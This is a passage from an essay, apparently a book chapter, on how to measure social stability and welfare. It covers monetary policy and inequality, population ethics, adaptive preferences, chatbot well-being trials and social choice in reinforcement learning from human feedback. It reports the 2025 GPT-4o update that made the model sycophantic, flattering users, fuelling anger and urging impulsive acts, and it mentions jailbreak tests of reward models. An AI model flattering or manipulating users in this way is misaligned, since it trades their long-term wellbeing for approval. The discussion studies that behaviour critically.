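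Models with unequal households drop that assumption, and the households in them disagree about policy. Nils Gornemann, Keith Kuester and Makoto Nakajima found in *Doves for the Rich, Hawks for the Poor?* (2016) that wealthy and retired households tend to favour a central bank that concentrates on inflation, while working households with little wealth prefer one that concentrates on unemployment. In Sushant Acharya, Edouard Challe and Keshav Dogra's *Optimal Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2023), a central bank that cares about unequal consumption gives less weight to the price level than it would if all households were alike. HANK stands for "heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian", the type of model the paper uses.

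Debts also affect whom steady prices help. Matthias Doepke and Martin Schneider calculated in *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (2006) that an unexpected bout of inflation in the United States would mainly hurt rich, old households, which own most of the bonds. The main winners would be young middle-class households with fixed-rate mortgages, because inflation shrinks the real value of what they owe. Inflation can also hurt the poor, because prices can rise faster than wages and small savings kept in cash lose value.

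Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf reviewed the evidence in *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (2023) and found that changes in interest rates affect different households through different channels, but affect their total consumption fairly evenly. If McKay and Wolf are right, a central bank can ignore distribution in many ordinary decisions without doing much harm. It cannot be sure of this in a long recession, when the losses fall most heavily on people without work.

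### Foreigners, animals and possible people

All these calculations count the welfare of a population that somebody has already chosen. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply under Volcker, countries that had borrowed in dollars had to pay much more. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not meet its payments, and a debt crisis spread across Latin America. A loss function that includes only American inflation and output gives these countries' losses no weight unless they affect the American economy. Defenders can argue that officials answer to their own citizens, as opponents of a worldwide social cost of carbon do, and that Mexico has its own central bank, but neither argument makes Mexicans' losses smaller.

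Almost every measure of economic stability leaves out animals. When bird flu reaches an American egg farm, the farmer has to kill the whole flock. A metric for food price stability includes the resulting rise in egg prices, but the hens affect it only through lost production. Many people think that a hen's suffering matters at least a little. The United States keeps about 300 million laying hens, so if each counted for a hundredth as much as a person, together they would count as much as three million people. Robbins found it hard to compare people's satisfactions, and comparing hens' with people's is harder because nobody can ask a hen what it would give up for a steadier life. But leaving hens out of the score still gives them a weight of zero, as it does with unpriced carbon.

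Some policies also affect how many people there will be. Birth rates usually fall in recessions, so a policy that prevents one can lead to people being born who otherwise would not have been. The Pareto condition gives no clear guidance here, because we don't know whether those people are better off than if they had never been born. The obvious formulas for comparing populations of different sizes also have unpleasant implications.

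- Under a *total* sum, ten million people with a welfare of 90 each, 900 million in all, are worse than a billion people with a welfare of 1. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.
- Under an *average*, a population of a million people with a welfare of 90 does better to add one person in agony, at −100, than a million people with good lives at 80. The first addition barely changes the average and the second lowers it to 85. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

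In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius proved that any ranking of populations that depends only on welfare and satisfies three modest conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. Two are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. The third is that a population with perfect equality can be worse than an equally large, unequal population with lower average welfare. One of the conditions is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. In later theorems, Arrhenius replaced these requirements with weaker ones and proved that no ranking satisfies all of those either.

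People can accept one of the implications, and some philosophers think the Repugnant Conclusion is less bad than it sounds. They may be right, but then they have to argue for it as a moral view. A council smoothing next year's budget can usually ignore the problem because its choice will hardly change who is born, but a government planning pensions or climate policy for the next century cannot. If the government judges stability by income or consumption per head, as Lucas did, it is already using an average, and fewer births among the poor can improve its score without making anyone better off.

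## Stability of feelings and stability of conditions

Income per head describes people's conditions and leaves out how they feel. A government that cares about stability could look at feelings instead. *Emotional stability* is steadiness in how people feel, as individuals or as a population. *Structural stability* is steadiness of institutions, incomes, services and ecosystems. Sometimes people have only one of them, as these cases illustrate, so a council can't simply measure whichever is cheaper.

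- *Both.* Finns have for years rated their lives at close to 8 out of 10 on average, in a country whose courts, schools and unemployment benefits change little from one year to the next.
- *Neither.* Unemployment in Greece rose from about 10% in 2009 to 27% in 2013, and the average life rating fell by more than a point.
- *Calm people, failing institutions.* In 2007 Icelanders were among the most satisfied people in international surveys. Their three largest banks held assets worth about nine times the country's yearly output, much of it bought with foreign loans, and all three collapsed within days of each other in October 2008.
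- *Distressed people, a reform that works.* Average anxiety in Britain rose from 3.0 out of 10 at the end of 2019 to 5.2 in late March 2020, as the first lockdown began. But the government's new furlough scheme paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, and unemployment stayed at about 4% that spring.

The British case also shows that structural stability depends on which variable is measured, since jobs held steady while schools closed. In the invented town, permanent workers might feel secure for twenty years under Keep and anxious during the early years of Close. A council that based its decision on those feelings would keep the industry open until the workers' incomes halved.

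### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction scale | a judgement about life as a whole | how the days feel, and the standard behind the judgement |
| Repeated mood sampling | feelings as they happen, or that evening | whether life is going as the person wants |
| Variance of mood | the size of the swings | whether the usual mood is good or bad |
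| Income volatility | changes in income | savings, debts, and whether the person chose the change |
| Continuity of services | time without the service | its quality, and who goes without |

On the best-known satisfaction scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, people rate how strongly they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". In mood sampling, a phone prompts people to rate how they feel, once or several times a day.

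The variance of those ratings is the obvious metric for emotional stability, but it is a poor goal on its own. Someone who rates every day 2 out of 10 has a variance of zero, while someone who alternates between 6 and 8 has a variance of 1, so the first person scores better despite being consistently miserable. A steady national average can also hide swings in individual ratings. If two people alternate daily between 3 and 7, and one is at 3 whenever the other is at 7, their average is always 5.

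Economists often measure income volatility by the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes, which misses fluctuations within the year. Jonathan Morduch and Rachel Schneider followed 235 American households for a year in *The Financial Diaries* (2017). A typical household's income was more than 25% above or below its average in about five months of the year.

Electricity companies commonly report two figures for continuity, the average time without power per customer and the average number of interruptions per customer. In the earlier example of a power shortage, the average time is one hour whether ten districts each lose power for an hour or one district loses it for ten hours, but the average number of interruptions is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A regulator that used only these two figures would therefore prefer to cut off one district for ten hours.

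### Getting used to bad conditions

The main argument against relying on feelings is that people adapt. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy, but still rated their happiness above the middle of the scale. The groups were small, and nobody had measured their happiness beforehand. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that life satisfaction fell after a disability began and recovered little. So people adapt to some conditions much more than to others. When they do adapt, their mood is resilient in Grimm and Wissel's sense, because it returns to its reference state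 even though the condition that lowered it has not changed.

People can also adapt what they want to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called the results *adaptive preferences*. The book's title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox doesn't notice his change of mind and would want the grapes again if he could reach them, but a satisfaction scale gives him the same score as the Stoic.

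Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, which asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally worse off. The widows may have come to regard poor health as normal, or they may have been reluctant to complain. Only the first is adaptation, but either way their answers were a poor guide to their health.

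Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In an Andhra Pradesh village without a reliable supply of clean water, malnourished women had shown little anger about their situation. After a government programme taught them about their condition and their rights, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent rose because the programme worked, so a metric for emotional stability would have counted the programme as a failure. Nussbaum and Sen want governments to look at people's *capabilities*, what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. Choosing which capabilities matter is openly a value judgement.

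### The comfort of believing that society is fair

Steady feelings may also depend on what people believe about their society. In *The Psychology of System Justification and the Palliative Function of Ideology* (2002), John Jost and Orsolya Hunyady proposed that people are motivated to see the existing order as fair, and that doing so relieves anxiety, guilt and discomfort even among those the order disadvantages. Their later paper, *Antecedents and Consequences of System-Justifying Ideologies* (2005), reports that people who hold such beliefs tend to have fewer negative feelings, but that self-esteem and well-being sometimes rise among advantaged groups and fall among disadvantaged ones.

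Jost, Wakslak and Tyler (2008) set up an arbitrary hierarchy in a simulation game. Participants who justified the system reported more satisfaction and less guilt and frustration. In two further studies, people with stronger system-justifying beliefs supported redistribution less, apparently because they felt less moral outrage. If that is right, the beliefs that ease people's distress also weaken pressure for reform.

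Later tests gave mixed results. Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues (2018) followed people in 18 countries and found that those who justified the system more had higher well-being later, whatever their status. Mark Brandt (2013) tested a different part of the theory, that disadvantaged people are especially inclined to see the system as legitimate, and found little support for it in large American and international surveys. Jessica Harding and Chris Sibley (2013) contrasted immediate benefits to well-being with longer-term harm. The review *The palliative function of system-justifying ideologies* cites a 2016 study of gay men and lesbians in Chile that reported opposite effects on well-being, and a 2019 study in which these beliefs narrowed the gap in well-being between groups by making people notice less discrimination.

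There is fairly good evidence that believing society is fair has some soothing effect, but the size and duration of that effect among disadvantaged people are uncertain. Even a modest effect creates a problem for a decision system that scores only feelings. Persuading people that their society is fair may be easier than making it fair, and the metric gives no extra credit for actual fairness.

### A society that scores well on both

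Requiring both emotional and structural stability may not be enough, as Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) illustrates. In its World State, technicians breed people for castes and stunt the lowest by limiting the oxygen their embryos receive. Recordings played during sleep teach children to like their future rank and work. Adults who feel low take soma, a drug that cheers them up without a hangover. Jobs, housing and entertainment are secure. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, explains that the state gave up free science, serious art and religion for the sake of stability. John, who grew up outside this society, replies that he claims the right to be unhappy.

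The World State would do well on every measure in the table above. Anyone who objects to it has to appeal to something they leave out, such as truth, freedom, or what the stunted workers could have become. Elster's argument also applies, because the state shapes people's wants without their knowledge.

*Hedonists*, who hold that a person's welfare depends only on how good or bad their experiences feel, would resist this conclusion. They can point out that readers imagine entering the World State with tastes they formed elsewhere, while people raised there would not miss Shakespeare, and that the World State is less happy than it looks, since it exiles its misfits. These replies weaken the example. But a consistent hedonist also has to accept that stunting an embryo does the resulting person no harm if they are content all their life, and most people find that very hard to believe.

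### Taking people at their word

A serious argument for hedonism is that if something never affects how a person's life feels, it is hard to explain how it could make that life worse for them. Hedonists can also accept Sen's example. Hunger and illness hurt regardless of what people tell a surveyor, so the widows' answers may show only that one question about health was a bad way to detect suffering. Asking the widows several times a day how they felt might have worked better.

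Another defence of relying on feelings is that overriding people's reports of contentment is paternalistic. Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that appeals to adaptation can be used to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Uma Narayan warned in *Minds of Their Own* (2002) against assuming that women who accept restrictive customs are dupes. She discussed veiled women in Old Delhi who disliked some aspects of veiling but kept to it for practical reasons, including their families' standing.

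These objections are strong against an official who assumes people have adapted whenever they are content with something the official would hate. They are weaker when there is evidence of adaptation, for example if people change their minds once they have more information and better options, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did. Neither feelings nor capabilities provide a neutral metric, because choosing between them requires a view on whether welfare consists only of feelings.

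### Values in the science of well-being

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that the science of well-being can be objective even though it has to take sides on what well-being is. She calls its findings *mixed claims*, meaning empirical claims about something whose definition relies on a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is a mixed claim, because testing it requires both data and a view about what well-being is.

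Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010) that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than Germans with jobs, but their average mood over the day was no worse. They felt somewhat sadder during similar activities, but had more time for pleasant ones. Whether unemployment lowered their well-being therefore depends on whether a researcher defines well-being as life satisfaction or as average mood.

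In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls it a big mistake for scientists to avoid the issue by reporting how unemployment relates to each measure and leaving others to say which one is well-being. She wants to keep mixed claims in science and control them with three rules. Researchers should bring out the value judgements in their measures, check whether people who disagree about values would still accept those judgements, and consult the people concerned. Otherwise, scientists may overlook their own assumptions or impose them on people with good reasons to reject them.

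Under this account, facts alone do not determine the measure, which supports premise 3. The account also shows that a value judgement need not be arbitrary or hidden. The consultation rule is the hardest to apply to a whole country, because the people concerned will often disagree.

### A chatbot that pleased its users

A chatbot can make millions of people feel better without changing anything else in their lives. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It could therefore please users while making their emotions less stable.

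OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

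In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Both accounts are OpenAI's explanations of its own mistake, and neither shows how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. But the users' approval was real, and OpenAI still concluded that it had been wrong to follow it.

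### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT had already tried to measure effects over a longer period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, and they exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

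None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, but this does not show that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may chat more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether using one is better than not using one.

Three newer trials compare how people feel during or just after a conversation with how they are doing weeks later. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked 296 first-year students to chat with a supportive chatbot, text another student or write one sentence in a journal every day (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems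 with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults chatbots whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

| Trial | During or just after conversations | Over the weeks |
|---|---|---|
| UBC, 2 weeks | less negative mood than after journaling | no less lonely than the journal group |
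| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | people felt better after a sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral one | less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | warm chatbots were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than cold ones at first | the lead shrank to 4 points, with no clear benefit to psychological or social health |

At UBC, only the students who texted another student became less lonely. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became sadder at the end of conversations as the weeks passed, even as they found the warm chatbots less engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences often used to train AI overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot.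 Giving users a choice therefore does not remove the problem.

These effects are mostly small, and other studies found no effect or the opposite one. In De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

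The most direct test of giving up AI is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users, who mostly used it for practical tasks, to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also saw more people in person. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly, so a metric that samples only mood can miss a reduction in loneliness. The result needs some caution because 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the end.

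Only a few studies follow people for a year, and they observe people's own choices instead of assigning them. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained more engaged with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being. According to the researchers' model, this was mainly because they spent less time with other people. Since the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they cannot tell which came first.

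Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but they did not find that chatbot use predicted feeling less connected. A system deciding whether to encourage chatbot companionship could therefore reach a different answer depending on which measure it used.

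### Now or later

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction changes the time horizon. Suppose one chatbot flatters a user and another is candid. The table gives invented figures for how far the user's mood is above or below normal each week.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Candid chatbot | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

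Over two weeks, the flattering chatbot scores 3 and the candid one −1. Over six weeks, the flattering one scores 0 and the candid one 3. The trials do not show a reversal this clear. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots were still slightly ahead after twenty conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between the chatbots in general emotional well-being after three weeks. But a company that tests each version for a few days has chosen the two-week horizon or something close to it, even if nobody discussed the choice.

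Even two weeks can be too short for a change in conditions to affect how people feel. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who had just finished fourteen days without AI felt no more competent or in control of their lives than the comparison group, but two weeks later they felt more competent and more in control than that group.

A longer horizon is not always better. Someone with a few days to live may reasonably want comfort more than the truth, while a teenager choosing a career has more reason to want the truth. A company that sets one horizon for all its users is choosing whose preferences to put first.

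Measuring satisfaction over a longer period also does not solve the problem of adaptation, and may make it worse. If a company waits ten years to ask people how satisfied they are, some of them may have got used to having fewer friends. A longer period might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's update, but it would not expose what is wrong with the World State, where most people are satisfied all their lives.

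## Learning the objective from people

Designers often find it hard to write down what a system should aim at, so many AI researchers recommend letting the system learn it from people. The thumbs-up ratings behind the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew were a crude version of this method. The method suggests a reply to premise 3, the claim that facts and logic do not determine the settings of a stability metric. What people want is a fact, and a system that learned it might not need designers to choose any values.

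### From comparisons to an objective

The standard method for chatbots is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. After many such comparisons, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every possible response a score. They adjust the scores until these predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
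4. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, the chance that a rater prefers y to z is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model then serves as the objective function.

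Nobody has written down a value so far, but developers have made several decisions that affect the result.

| Decision | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Who rates | people who are never asked have no influence on the scores |
| What they compare | a plan that the model never wrote gets no ratings |
| Over what period they judge | harm that appears later counts only if raters foresee it |
| How to pool disagreement | the scores follow some raters more than others |

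The first decision often depends on whom a company can hire. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors reflects some combination of those contractors' preferences, not society's. A better sample would help, but someone has to decide which population it should represent, and no sample can include people who are not yet born.

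### The discount factor

A system that makes a series of decisions also needs a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. Developers usually multiply the reward at each step by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the system tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. At a γ of 0.99 it is 100 steps, although about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point. A hundred steps is about three months if the system acts once a day, and a century if it acts once a year, so a developer who copies 0.99 between projects with different step lengths can greatly change the horizon without noticing. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% a year with yearly steps and about 3,800% a year with daily steps. At the daily-step rate, a harm one year away counts for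 less than 3% of the same harm today.

For the invented town, Keep and Close almost tied at a discount rate of 7%. A system that decides every five years would need a γ of about 0.71 to match that rate, which gives an effective horizon of 3.5 periods, or 17 years. It would choose Close with a longer horizon and Keep with a shorter one.

Developers often choose γ for technical reasons. Systems tend to learn faster and more reliably with a short horizon, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite if γ is 1. Even if these reasons are good, the people who live beyond the horizon lose influence.

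Learning γ from people raises another problem, because people differ in how much they discount the future. As with the experts' discount rates, averaging people's factors gives a different result from averaging the weights those factors imply. No single γ reproduces the average of the weights at every step, because patient people account for a larger share of that average as the delay grows. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* argues that the reward must then depend on the past as well as the present.

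### A vote inside the training

Suppose a company trains a system to advise the invented town. Five raters compare three recommendations: A, to keep the industry open; B, to close it in stages; and C, to close it at once. Three raters are permanent workers and rank them A, B, C. The other two are casual workers and rank them B, C, A. A would beat both B and C by 3 to 2 in head-to-head votes.

The reward model nevertheless gives B the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, the points rule from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, with two points for a first choice and one for a second. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2.

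The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted win rate across all comparisons equals its actual win rate, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options by their actual win rates. These are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, the Borda points divided by ten.

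In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A single scale cannot match all three comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

Training can then magnify a small lead. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, in the ideal result of the fourth step, each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × score), where a weaker penalty for drifting means a larger β. If all three recommendations were equally likely at first and β is 10, the system ends up recommending B about 95% of the time.

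Small changes to the procedure make A the winner.

| Procedure | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 7 | B |
| Nobody includes C | 3 | 2 | A |
| Include a near copy of A, which every rater places just behind A | 11 | 9 | A |
| Permanent workers pretend to prefer C to B | 6 | 4 | A |

No rater prefers C to B, yet including C determines which of the other options wins. Fitting a single reward therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

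Near copies are common because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that are close to many others. Someone still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as close.

Cleaning the data can have the same effect. Many developers treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's answer for each pair. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many other options each one beats. A beats two and B beats one, so the system would now advise the town to keep its industry, although no rater has changed their mind.

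The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of both casual workers, so someone who cares about compromise could still defend B. Someone who thinks that three votes should beat two could defend A instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that methods of this kind "are not value-neutral optimization procedures", because each contains a rule for making collective decisions.

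The choice of rule matters less when raters agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that standard preference learning ranks options by their average utility if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every option. This condition is plausible when raters are all trying to judge whether a summary is accurate and sometimes make mistakes, but implausible for the town, where people disagree because a policy helps some of them and hurts others.

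### How much people care

A comparison shows which option a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students with low incomes. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour omitting them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out, just as it would under majority voting.

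No amount of data of this kind solves the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any learning method that uses only such comparisons will, for some populations, rank options differently from their average utility. They also warn against simply following whoever cares most, since the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility this can cost. They describe a reward model as the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's answers. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. If every user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

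(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and κ measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. When κ is 5, someone who gets 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable average, however many users take part.

RLHF can do much worse, especially when it includes the penalty for drifting. *Nash learning from human feedback* comes close to the limit when κ is large. It uses no reward model and searches for a way of responding that raters would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. In the town, it would select A. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary use comes close to them.

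Asking each rater more questions can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater reveal how many people of each type there are, which is enough to maximise any social welfare function. But someone still has to choose the function. In their example, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities ranks the two responses equally, but multiplying them favours the first.

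Raters can also disagree because their employer gave them different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and tested them with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness ratings gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for the model trained on both. The model trained on the harmlessness ratings was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

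They then trained a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one, so that disagreement stays visible. Judging responses by the bottom of that range lowered the rate to 13%, with little loss of helpfulness. Choosing how far down the range to look means deciding how cautious to be, much like choosing the risk aversion in Lucas's formula.

### Cycles, and a failure of unanimity

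Theorists have since found deeper problems with putting everyone's preferences on one scale. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match the majority's choice for every pair only if those choices contain no cycle. They also proved that with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The committee that ranked steady prices, steady jobs and a steady exchange rate had such a cycle.

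This second theorem assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, with some chance of every possible ranking. Real people's views are less random. A cycle among thousands of responses may also involve only three paraphrases of the same answer, which would be harmless. The result matters more when the cycle is among the best options. Nash learning then mixes them, so it would recommend each of the committee's goals a third of the time. A chatbot can vary its answers in this way to reflect a divided public, but a central bank has to set one interest rate.

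*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Luise Ge and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system can even rank two options against the wishes of every rater. An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows why with only one rater, who values steadier jobs twice as much as steadier prices.

| Policy | Steadiness of prices | Steadiness of jobs |
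|---|---|---|
| Large reform | +1 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Small swap | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The only rater likes the large reform best and prefers the small swap to no change. The reward model must score the policies with one weight for prices and one for jobs, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The best-fitting weights are about 0.998 for prices and 0.06 for jobs, because the large reform differs so much from the other policies, and mostly in prices. These weights put the small swap below no change, contrary to the rater's preference.

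Without the limit on the weights, a model could satisfy this rater completely. But when several raters disagree, large weights increase the penalty for errors on disputed comparisons, which has a similar effect to a limit. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can still fail in this way if their parameters are bounded. Under suitable assumptions, simple reward models avoid the failure if the comparisons cover every direction evenly and are all equally large. Real data are nothing like this, but the result gives developers a reason to choose their comparisons carefully. A company whose examples are mostly about prices may teach a system to neglect jobs, even if its raters care about jobs.

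Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take a more open approach. They estimate each person's preferences separately and then maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, if necessary with limits on how much any person or group may lose. They tried this on real preferences about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, language model responses and trolley problems (choices about who dies in an accident). The method is not neutral, because the planner has to supply the welfare weights and the limits, but people can see and dispute them.

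They also studied rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One of these is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences. In the town, this rule would recommend A three times in five and B two times in five. The permanent workers would have no reason to pretend they prefer C to B.

### The operator's goals and society's

A system can learn its operator's goals perfectly and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and *socially aligned* if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and leaves it running even though it also makes politics more polarised. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but the polarisation means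 it is not socially aligned.

Learning from Mark more accurately would not help, because the polarisation harms other people, an effect economists call an *externality*. Similarly, if the town's permanent workers owned the advisory system, it could serve them faithfully by recommending A and ignoring its effect on casual workers.

In principle, a social welfare function would define what society wants. Korinek and Balwit doubt that society has complete preferences, so they propose a more modest standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts rankings on which people generally agree. All five raters prefer B to C, so a socially aligned system would not recommend closing the industry at once. The standard leaves the choice between A and B open.

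This reduces what the system's designers have to decide for other people, but it requires a threshold for general agreement. Korinek and Balwit allow slightly less than unanimity. If the threshold fell to 60%, the raters' answers would also rank A above B. At two thirds, the committee's majorities would form a cycle, so a low threshold can bring back the problem the standard was meant to avoid. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so the standard gives the least guidance on questions that affect a whole country.

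### Systems with a social objective

Before language models became common, researchers trained AI systems to pursue a goal for a whole society. In *The AI Economist* (2020), researchers at Salesforce simulated workers who gather materials, trade and build houses. The workers learned to do well for themselves, while a planner learned to set taxes to raise equality multiplied by productivity. The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

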